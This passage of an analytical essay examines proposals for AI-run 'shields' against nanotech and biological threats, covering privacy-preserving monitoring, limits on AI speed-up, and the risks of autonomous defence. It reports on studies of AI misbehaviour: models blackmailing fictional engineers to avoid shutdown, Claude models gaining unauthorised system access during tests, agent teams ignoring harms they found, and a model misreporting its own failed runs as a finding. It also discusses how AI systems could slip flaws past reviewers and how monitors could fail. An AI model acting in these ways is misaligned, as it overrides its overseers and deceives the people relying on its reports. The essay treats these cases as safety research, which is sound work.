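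The judge might not have been much of a barrier either. The Foresight Institute notes that the court overseeing the agency's surveillance approved nearly every request. A better design would split the data among separate owners from the start, so that the analysis couldn't run without the protections.

### A shield whose parts watch one another

Peterson and colleagues propose a monitoring system meant to protect privacy and resist abuse. They reject ordinary top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. They also discuss the writer David Brin's alternative, in which everybody can watch everybody, including the authorities. This could restrain abuse but would destroy privacy. The Foresight Institute adds that mutual surveillance would favour whoever could best afford to analyse the recordings.

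In the proposed multipolar shield, sensors would encrypt what they record, and automated agents would reveal it only when it met agreed criteria. The designs would be public so that rivals could inspect and simulate them before anyone built the machines. The owners would then deploy their parts simultaneously, although the proposal includes no simple solution to the risk that one state deploys first. The other parts could overpower a rogue one, which is meant to satisfy the condition in Hanson's argument that the other powers survive if one fails.

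The Foresight Institute compares this to Ethereum, a blockchain whose many computers check one another's work. Those computers can check a calculation by repeating it, but they can't repeat a sensor's observation of a distant laboratory. If somebody feeds the sensor false data, the network will accept it. Programmers call this the oracle problem. The institute says it becomes pressing only once people have solved all the other problems. That seems too relaxed, because an attacker who can replay an old recording to a camera doesn't need to break the cryptography.

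Using sensors from several owners would make monitoring harder to corrupt, but it could also make leaks more likely. Suppose five owners each put a sensor in a laboratory, and an attacker has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting each one. The attacker would corrupt a majority only about once in 100,000 attempts. But if any one corrupted sensor can leak the laboratory's secrets, the chance of a leak rises from 1 per cent with one sensor to about 5 per cent with five. Splitting the data so that nobody can read it without three owners' shares protects it after the split, but a corrupted sensor could still leak what it observes before then.

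Hidden leaks may be the harder problem. The Foresight Institute admits that other parts of the shield could detect an illegitimate use of force but not somebody copying a file. A system that protects privacy is deliberately opaque, but its owners would have to prove that it isn't secretly passing information to anyone. Cryptography can prove that a message followed the rules, but not that no other message was sent. To check that, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and its connections, which means trusting the inspectors as well.

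The proposal also protects better against one rogue owner than against a majority that agrees to abuse the system. If most owners are governments that want to suppress separatists, their suspicion of one another will not protect the separatists. Citizens would need some parts to belong to organisations that their governments don't control.

The institute admits a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It still favours trying to build one, because it expects cheap sensors and armed robots to spread anyway, without internal controls. One of its suggestions, which would be feasible now, is to put a recorder on every machine able to kill people and make the footage public after a delay. It would accept a delay of twenty years at first and hopes to negotiate a shorter one later.

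### Practice in 2026

Ordinary surveillance in 2026 has few of these protections. Flock sells networks of cameras that read number plates, and the July issue of security researcher Bruce Schneier's newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2026), includes an item on people using them for stalking. This is the same kind of abuse as LoveInt, but with local cameras instead of NSA databases. Denver and some other American cities are dropping Flock. In his *July 2026 Archives*, Schneier doubts that this makes a difference, and quotes a commentator who compares switching to a rival brand such as Axon to a gambling addict changing betting sites. The commentator adds that Axon's cameras can also collect personal details well beyond the number plate. Structured transparency would restrict what an officer can look up, which changing supplier doesn't do.

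The wording of the rules is another weakness. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War* notes that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" much more broadly than federal regulations do. A ban on it could therefore permit much of what voters think it forbids. The agreed criteria for a shield would have the same problem, and several governments would have to interpret them in several languages. AI has also made it trivial to profile millions of people, as David Bader observed, so people are losing the privacy they had when there was too much data for anyone to read.

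Privacy-preserving checks also work in practice, but on much easier questions than a shield would face. Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used multiparty computation to find tax fraud, by comparing one company's reported purchases with another's reported sales without collecting either company's records. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its Wallet app, so that people can prove they are old enough for a service without giving their date of birth. In both cases the data is structured and the question has a definite answer. A shield would have to interpret video, equipment logs and chemical orders, determine whether together they indicate a weapon, and convince hostile governments that no other information had been revealed.

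Number plates would be a sensible place to start testing monitoring that protects privacy. A camera network could compare each plate with an encrypted list of stolen cars and delete any that don't match, and existing methods are probably good enough for that. If cities won't insist on such safeguards for their own residents' cars, rival states are unlikely to manage them for their weapons laboratories.

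## Why do advocates rely on AI to build the shield?

Nearly every monitoring scheme described so far needs a way to interpret its recordings. Bostrom's freedom tags are the clearest example. If one officer could follow ten people at once for an eight-hour shift, watching eight billion people around the clock would take 2.4 billion officers, roughly two-thirds of the world's workforce. Advocates of active shields want AI to do that work. They also want AI to design the shield and to respond to threats faster than people could.

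### Three jobs for AI

Designing the shield takes the most invention. Freitas's patrol of 10²¹ robots exists only as a calculation, and Drexler required a shield to cope with anything intelligent opponents could build. Nobody knows how to design such a shield. But designers can work in private and at their own pace, and others can check a design before anyone builds it, so most mistakes would only cause delays.

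Interpreting sensor data takes less invention but far more reliability. An AI checking ten million sites a day would have to be right billions of times a year, using data that some people had deliberately made misleading.

A shield's response must above all be fast, because fast replicators could outgrow the defence while an operator was still confirming the alarm. Speed doesn't require much intelligence, as an airbag has none and fires within a few hundredths of a second. But the shield would need permission to act without human approval, and an AI clever enough to run it might not be trustworthy enough to have that permission.

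A shield could use AI for some of these jobs and not others. AI might design the sensors and interceptors, while a simple fixed rule decides when to fire, as in Drexler's missile defence with its threshold of about a thousand missiles. Most of the argument about AI and shields concerns the design work, because a shield has to be designed before it can operate.

### A million years of engineering in one year

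In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler based his hopes for automated design on the speed of electronics. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, and signals in electronic circuits travel about a million times faster. He inferred that a machine organised like a brain, but made of electronics, might think about a million times faster than a person. Automated engineers running at that speed could do a million years of engineering in one year.

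He needed a figure of that size to support his bolder conclusion, that engineers might build a shield against every physically possible threat. Such a shield can be complete only when its designers have no new threats left to discover, and at the pace of human research that could take longer than civilisation has existed.

Thinking is only part of engineering, however. Suppose that a tenth of the work consists of physical tests that nobody can speed up. If w is the share of the work that stays slow and s is how much faster the rest becomes, then

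overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w = 0.1 and s = 1,000,000, the overall speedup is almost exactly ten, so a year of work would yield ten years of progress instead of a million. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

| Share of work that stays slow | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI a million times faster |
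|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| One tenth | 5.3 years | 9.2 years | 10 years |
| One hundredth | 9.2 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| One millionth | 10 years | 100 years | 500,000 years |

The table gives the years of progress made in one year. If a tenth of the work stays at its old pace, AI that is ten times faster than people delivers about half of the possible gain, and making it another hundred thousand times faster less than doubles the result. To get half a million years of progress at that speed, a project that now takes a year could include only about 32 seconds of unavoidable waiting.

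Drexler's partial answer was that small machines also move quickly. He estimated that an assembler's arm, about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, could move back and forth about fifty million times faster. Contests between threats and shields in a space the width of a hair might therefore end almost at once. But a shield must also leave a forest alive, and testing whether it attacks seeds that sprout in spring means waiting for spring. This argument also holds only if assemblers already exist. Until they do, experiments can go only as fast as today's laboratories allow, and CBN's researchers needed a new tool molecule for every pair of carbon atoms they placed.

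The slow tenth of the work could shrink, because good simulations could reduce the number of tests and laboratories can run many tests side by side. If AI halved the waiting, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Compressing ten years into six months would be a twentyfold speed-up, which is possible only if at most a twentieth of the work stays slow.

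So the million years looks out of reach for anything that has to work outdoors, and without it, the case for a shield against every possible threat loses most of its support. But AI might still take five years to develop a shield that would take people fifty, and that could easily decide whether the shield is ready in time.

### From a nanny to a set of tools

AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving all three jobs to a single machine, which he called an "AI Nanny". In his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, the "Singularity" means a runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond human control. The AI Nanny would hold back this growth and other dangerous technologies while people worked out what to do.

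Goertzel imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people surpass apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing technologies that threatened its mission. It would also be built to strongly resist changing its own goals or quickly raising its own intelligence, to avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

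The time limit is a sensible response to the fear of permanent tyranny, though 200 years is a long time to live under a bad ruler. The majority rule would be hard to apply, because the machine would have to predict what billions of people would think about plans they had never heard of. Somebody would also have to build an AI well above human level before the Nanny could start preventing dangerous AI, so it could not protect against mistakes in its own construction.

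In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify "existential safety systems" as a multistakeholder objective, meaning one that concerns many people or institutions at once. The idea is therefore closer to the Foresight Institute's multipolar shield than to a nanny with one set of goals. Their general case for using AI is that safe and robust systems could automate a wide range of measures against other catastrophes. They caution that none of their research directions is guaranteed to help, and they discuss the possible harmful side effects of each.

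Critch and Krueger also argue that AI could threaten human survival without being general or reaching human level. Such AI could probably also help with defence. A program that only screened orders for synthetic DNA would not be an AI nanny, but it could do part of the interpreting.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler now treats advanced AI as a wide range of services that people direct, rather than as a single mind. Together, these services would give their users "hypercapability", the ability to quickly develop solutions to very complex problems and deploy them at scale. AI could design defensive systems, help to build the means of verifying them, plan their deployment, and search for terms that rival governments could accept. He doesn't require every AI system to be impartial or trustworthy, because systems with different biases can check one another's work.

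His timetable has also become much more cautious since 1986. He suggests that credible schedules for changing how countries arm themselves might take years instead of decades, and that realistic scenarios might be compressed into months. The formula gives roughly that range when a tenth or a twentieth of the work stays slow.

Cross-checking is an advantage over the Nanny, though AI services that learned from mostly the same data could miss the same problems. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* also makes hypercapability depend on "coherent objectives", which Drexler concedes in a note are problematic. Somebody must decide what a shield counts as a threat and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, and faster engineering does not make those decisions easier.

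### Why AI should come first

If AI is to build the shield, it has to arrive before the threats do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which Critch and Krueger cite for their own claim. He thought it was nearly impossible to stop a technology everywhere, but that people might have some influence over which technologies came earlier.

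Yudkowsky worried about the plan to develop nanotechnological shields before nanotechnological weapons, because offence usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns, for example, appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and people used smallpox in war before there was a vaccine. He argued that an AI that reliably wanted what was good for people would help greatly with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not help make AI friendly. It could even make matters worse by giving careless people enormous computers on which to build AI.

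Bostrom had argued similarly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He reasoned that if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care.

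The argument is sound if AI is equally dangerous whether it comes before or after nanotechnology. But developing AI first may mean developing it in a hurry. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction if people face it alone and 2 per cent if they have safe AI to help. Suppose also that AI carries a 5 per cent risk if it comes second, after more years of safety research. Developing nanotechnology first then gives a total risk of 14.5 per cent. Developing AI first is safer only if AI's own risk is below about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how much the extra years would reduce the danger from AI. Bostrom himself gave weight to this in *Superintelligence* (2014), noting that a later arrival would leave more time to solve the problem of control.

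AI has come before molecular nanotechnology. AI systems are now widely used, while the nearest thing to an assembler has placed 18 carbon atoms in a pattern. It is less clear that this is the order Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted, since both meant an AI that was safe and far more capable than people. With engineered pathogens, there was little choice about the order, because laboratories could already modify viruses when both men were writing.

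### The attacker can use AI too

An AI that can design a shield can probably also design the weapons the shield is meant to stop. It has to design them, because a shield can't be properly tested without good attacks. If attackers obtain a similar AI, both sides work faster, and it isn't obvious which one gains.

Suppose a shield takes 30 years of work, including three years of unavoidable testing, while a weapon takes ten years, including six months of testing. The weapon needs less testing because its makers don't care whether it also kills the soil. If both projects start together without AI, the weapon is finished 20 years before the shield. If both sides have extremely fast AI, each project takes about as long as its testing, so the gap shrinks to about two and a half years. In this example, AI helps the defenders even though the attackers have it too.

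The example leaves out how many groups can attack. If only one group could build the weapon without AI, the total danger would be 20 group-years. If AI lets a hundred groups build it, and each is a danger for two and a half years, the total is 250 group-years, more than twelve times as much. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly speeds up skilled people or mainly gives their abilities to people who lacked them. Turchin's worry about cheap technology reaching more and more users applies to AI as much as to DNA synthesis.

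Advocates may point out that governments and large companies will always have more computers than someone in a basement, but slow testing reduces the value of that advantage. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work for either side, a defender whose AI does the rest a million times faster than people makes less than twice as much progress as an attacker whose AI does it ten times faster.

Drexler relies instead on the number of machines. He considers the term "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on about the same scale. He argues that a coalition could build defences in overwhelming quantity, while verification could keep anyone from building new offensive systems to match. This is another form of the home-ground advantage, with AI providing the factories. It would work well against an attacker who needs many machines, but less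 well against one who needs only a single speck and a few undisturbed hours.

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* also states that no competitor can confidently predict the outcome of a conflict in which both sides use adaptive AI. Drexler uses this uncertainty to argue, persuasively, for cooperation between rival powers, but it also applies to a fight between a shield and whatever gets past verification. Cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both already use AI, is the closest thing to a test of how such a fight would go.

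### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has begun to speed up its own development. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier speed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

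A twofold speedup is far short of a millionfold one, and is about what the formula gives if AI did half of the work instantly and none of the rest. Bot Mutiny adds that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica notes, so the speedup may grow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

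Counting code shows how the formula can mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa's opinion in a METR note (2026) was that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could produce, assuming the new code was as good as the old. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and extra code can partly substitute for other work, a standard economic model gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8. Under a strict bottleneck, where every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, a researcher who spent half the day on that other work could at most double the code, so the eightfold increase would be impossible.

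Researchers have evidently shifted their work toward tasks that now take less effort. The extra code may also be less valuable. One person who responded to Kwa could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. A shield project could gain in the same way by simulating thousands of sensor designs that nobody would have bothered to simulate before.

AI models are weaker at judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that a task completed to that level is still a failed task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and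 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

In the October test, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be serious in a shield. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, the units of text a model produces, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI interpreting a shield's sensor data has to distinguish faults in its own equipment from events in the world. If it confused the two, it might attack a harmless site because a batch of detectors had failed.

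These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually does it acceptably on the first attempt.

### Testing is already the slow part

Research outside AI companies looks more like Drexler's problem, since it involves soil, cells and machines as well as software. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that means working a little under a fifth faster. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. Codreanu and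 colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

This is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking more than experiments. Academic scientists seem to use it mostly for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 of them and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. The scientists also followed up on about a third of the AI's answers, so checking takes up some of the time saved.

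How much the bottleneck matters depends on the field. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a proposed answer almost immediately, and *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) credits this with progress on problems that had been open for decades. Tests in biomedicine are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of an answer. AI could probably improve a shield's cryptography soon, because that work is mathematical, but any part that has to recognise a pathogen or survive in a forest would need slow, expensive tests like those in biomedicine.

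To detect changes, a shield would need a record of what harmless soil, breweries and laboratories look like through all four seasons. Collecting that record takes at least a year, but defenders could start now with existing instruments, without waiting for better AI.

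## Could the shield or its AI become the danger?

A shield would need that record of harmless soil and laboratories because its own machines could destroy them. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that nothing could prevent Drexler's shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. He also thought that shields against robots and engineered organisms could not be ready in time, and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves.

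### When an immune system attacks the body

In an autoimmune disease, immune cells mistake healthy tissue for an invader. Most people never get a serious autoimmune disease, so the claim that "nothing could prevent it" is too strong. Humanity can survive the cases that do occur because each person has a separate immune system. But a worldwide shield would have only one biosphere to protect, and a design fault could show up everywhere at once.

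The damage would depend heavily on whether the shield's machines copy themselves. Freitas's patrol of 10²¹ robots would need about a year to inspect every plant and animal cell. If a fault made the robots destroy cells at the same rate, they would kill about 0.3 per cent of all cells a day. That would be a catastrophe within weeks, but people would have some time to switch the patrol off, provided the switch still worked. Defenders that multiplied as fast as the replicators they were fighting could do the same damage within a day. Freitas's preference for defenders that can't copy themselves therefore answers part of Joy's objection, but it didn't satisfy Joy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his reply to Freitas in late 2000, in which he called any such nanoshield "outlandishly dangerous" and said he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

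Joy's claim about side effects is harder to dismiss. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles. Something similar is almost certainly true of a shield against replicators, because a machine that can find and dismantle any replicator in a forest can probably dismantle the forest too.

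In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Joy also said that a defence against viruses would have to stop every one, including unknown ones, and he called this impossible. The requirement makes the autoimmune problem worse, because a shield that must stop every threat has to attack on weaker evidence.

### What did Drexler propose to hand over to AI?

John Robert Marlow, a journalist and novelist, objected to the AI more than to the nanomachines. In a mailing-list exchange in January 2001, he wrote that creating something smarter than people "and then handing it all the weapons" didn't seem very bright. Yudkowsky answered that it seemed brighter than handing all the weapons to a human, given what humans do with them.

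Michael Butler, another list member, doubted that Drexler had proposed this and asked where he had written it. Marlow replied with two passages from *Engines of Creation*. In the first, Drexler planned to use replicators and AI systems to give the defenders overwhelming strength, with designs equivalent to a million-year lead in technology. The second described the orbital missile defence, which senses, assesses and acts by itself. Marlow argued that the shield would be useless unless its weapons were superior to all others. He denied saying that one AI would control every shield, but admitted that he tended to picture it that way.

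Butler pointed out that Drexler wrote "AI systems" in the plural. He added that not all tiny computers run AI, that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent, and that a system that is smart enough may be much safer than one that is too smart.

Butler's reading was closer to the text. In the first passage the AI mainly contributes to the designs, and in the second a fixed rule decides when to fire, which doesn't require anything smarter than people. But Marlow was right that a shield needs enough force to defeat any attacker. Drexler's orbital defence is outside the generals' control, so whoever writes the program or can change it later controls that force.

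### When there is no time for human review

Whether a person can approve each response depends on how fast the threat grows. In Freitas's model, the replicators' mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each replication time. If an operator takes ten minutes to confirm an alarm, machines with a replication time of 100 seconds go through six replication times, and their mass grows by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. For machines that need 1,000 seconds, the factor is e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the defenders could tolerate the delay.

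Without human review, somebody has to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies an attack. Let p be the chance that a suspected threat is real, L the number of people who die if the shield ignores a real threat, and C the number who die if it attacks something harmless. If an attack on a real threat always succeeds and kills nobody, then ignoring the alarm costs pL lives on average and attacking costs (1 − p)C. Attacking costs fewer lives when

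p > C / (C + L)

For a threat that would kill all eight billion people, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Deaths from one wrongful response | Attack if the chance of a real threat exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 2 |

The second row already has terrible implications. Suppose a shield responds to 3,650 alarms a year, each with a one in eight million chance of being real, and each wrongful response kills 1,000 people. The shield would kill about 3.65 million people a year to remove a yearly extinction risk of about one in 2,200. The expected deaths caused and prevented are about equal, but it is hard to imagine any public accepting this. A classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish a chance of one in eight million from one in eight billion, so the threshold would be mostly guesswork.

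The better option is to make mistaken responses less harmful. If the shield's first move is to seal off an area or stop machines from moving, it can act on weak evidence and leave the decision to destroy anything to a human. This would work against most slow or local outbreaks, but not against a weapon that does its damage immediately.

Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, tried to solve the same problem. He considered destroying an outbreak with nuclear weapons but concluded that there would be no time to verify the alarm, and a mistaken launch would kill millions. Leaving the launch to an AI would save time but add the risk of computer error or malice. He called active shields "seemingly suicidal" and proposed covering the planet with simple machines that would dismantle only hostile replicators. He expected false alarms to do little harm because these machines would spare living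 things.

Each machine in Marlow's swarm would continually transmit a signal that all was well. If the signals in an area weakened, the surrounding machines would multiply and attack. An enemy would gain nothing by jamming the signals, because that would trigger the same response, but an electrical fault or a solar storm might trigger it too. The machines are supposed to multiply until they have defeated the enemy. In a false alarm there is no enemy to defeat, so something else has to stop them.

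To guard against faults, the swarm would have no central command, and its healthy parts would attack any part that misbehaved. That could work if the faulty part were small, but if a software error affected half the swarm, each half might classify the other as faulty. Marlow admitted that nobody could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale. He called his plan "clearly insane", but thought that doing without it was probably more insane.

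### The circularity argument

Even a shield that responded perfectly might depend on something more dangerous than itself. The circularity argument runs as follows:

1. A complete shield would stop every technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, and only an AI far more capable than people could design or run one.
2. An AI that capable could itself cause an existential catastrophe.
3. Nothing less than a complete shield could reliably stop such an AI.

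It follows that when this AI first exists, nothing can reliably stop it, so people have to face at least one existential risk unshielded.

The AI could be dangerous even if it obeyed people, because an AI that could design every defence could also design weapons for an owner who asked for them. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies.

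None of this makes building a shield a mistake unless the project adds more risk from AI than it removes from other sources, which depends on whether people would build the AI anyway. Suppose the AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and the shield removes 5 percentage points of other risk. If nobody would otherwise build the AI, the project does more harm than good. If there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody would, the project adds only about one point of AI risk and is worth doing. But if the project also hurried the AI's makers and raised the AI's risk from 10 to 15 per cent, it would add about six points and do more harm than good.

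By 2026 several companies were racing to build more capable AI for reasons unrelated to shields, so the second case is closer to reality than the first. Even so, the possibility of haste is a good reason not to use the promise of a shield to justify a faster race.

Yudkowsky accepted most of the circularity argument in 2001 and concluded that people should build AI first. He wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the product of the chances that AI came before nanotechnology, that a friendly AI was possible, and that the first group to build AI made it friendly. If each were 80 per cent, humanity would have a 51 per cent chance. He expected nanotechnology without AI to end in a short war, so he considered even poor odds worth taking. Someone who gave nanotechnology without AI a 60 per cent chance of going well would want to wait before building AI.

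### Leaving only the attackers equipped

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies to critics such as Joy, who wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, that trying to block molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous. Freitas and Merkle argue that such attempts will fail and will mainly slow the responsible groups who would have developed defences. Attackers would then have weapons for which nobody had countermeasures.

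The law professor Glenn Reynolds recalls that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later bombarded London. Nearly seventy years separate the two events, so the example is weak evidence against bans. The argument is plausible without it, since careful laboratories are more likely than secret ones to obey a ban. By late 2003 even Joy was saying that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start".

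This is a good case for having defences, but not for an autonomous, AI-controlled shield. Freitas and Merkle's own recommendations are more modest. They would ban the most dangerous systems, allow safe ones, watch for abuse and prepare defences in advance. They compare the response to firefighting, which escalates from a kitchen extinguisher through sprinklers and fire engines to aircraft that drop retardant on forests. Most fires never need the aircraft, but defenders facing a fast replicator might have to start with their largest response.

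### Narrow systems and human approval

Butler's phrase "smart enough" suggests a way around the first premise. If separate narrow systems can design sensors, screen DNA orders and plan patrols, a shield may never need a single AI that outperforms people at everything. This approach probably works for a partial shield, since a program that recognises a known pathogen doesn't need to understand politics. It is less convincing for a complete shield, which would have to anticipate whatever intelligent opponents might invent.

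Narrowness also doesn't prevent wrongful responses. Marlow thought his machines might destroy the Earth even though they would have no intentions. Giving a general AI a narrow task doesn't make it a narrow system either. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A shield's AI would also have a narrow task, but with far more powerful tools.

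People can approve a shield's design without the time pressure of approving its responses, and the AI that proposed the design would never need to control the finished machine. This reply is strongest when an objective test can show whether the design works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in other AI models. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to separate tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

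Chen and colleagues chose those faults partly because public benchmarks already measured them. They cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Much of the work on a shield would be hard to supervise. Contests could measure how often a design defeats known replicators, but nobody has a benchmark for whether it would avoid damaging a rainforest over fifty years.

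Reviewers would also have to catch nearly every dangerous flaw. If a design contains 50 such flaws and the reviewers have an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each one, they have about a 61 per cent chance of catching them all. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 95 per cent. An AI trying to get a flaw past the reviewers would put it where they were least likely to look, so the real chance could be much lower.

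### Can AI systems check one another?

The Foresight Institute prefers many parts that restrain one another to a single trusted controller. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann open their paper with James Madison's remark that a government must first control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. AI systems with different designs and owners might keep a shield under control by checking one another. As with redundant parts, this works only if the systems make different mistakes, and they must actually do the checking.

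Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI would be equally trustworthy alone or in a group, because only humans evolved to win power struggles in tribes. He overlooked the simpler problem that members of a group may leave the checking to someone else.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, in which every member ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14.

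Teams usually missed more cases than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Test results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, are therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

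Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program and discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to others. Across all the models, single agents outperformed teams on the sepsis task by an average of 24 points. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

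Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. But a multipolar shield is supposed to avoid giving anyone that kind of authority. A safety lead that could overrule every part would be a single point of failure, and an attacker would try to corrupt it first.

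The study doesn't rule out mutual checking. All its agents were cooperating copies of one model, whereas rival owners would have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems. It also counted a program as safer if it missed fewer patients, and treating a healthy patient cost only money. A shield's missed threats and false alarms can both kill people, so a safety lead that made the system more cautious about missing threats might also make it more likely to attack harmless targets.

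### Behaviour in situations nobody trained for

An AI that behaves well in training may behave differently in a new situation, and the hardest attack for a shield to stop would be one unlike any before it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write, as more of their reasoning happens without words.

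Training directly against a fault can hide it. Tests had shown models from several companies blackmailing fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* (2026), training models on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail in the test but did not make them behave better in separate audits. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour generalised better. A shield's developers would also be tempted to train the AI on every contest it lost, which would improve its record without necessarily preparing it for a new kind of attack.

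In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A complete shield would probably need one of those future models. Today's models can already propose designs for people to test, but the evidence that they are aligned is too weak to justify letting one take irreversible action by itself.

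Developers could gather better evidence by running an AI on real sensor data for several years with no power to respond and counting how many harmless things it would have attacked. The trial would cost little compared with a shield and could start with threats that already exist. Developers would learn much less about missed attacks, which are too rare to count.

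## What do defences against cyberattacks and pathogens show?

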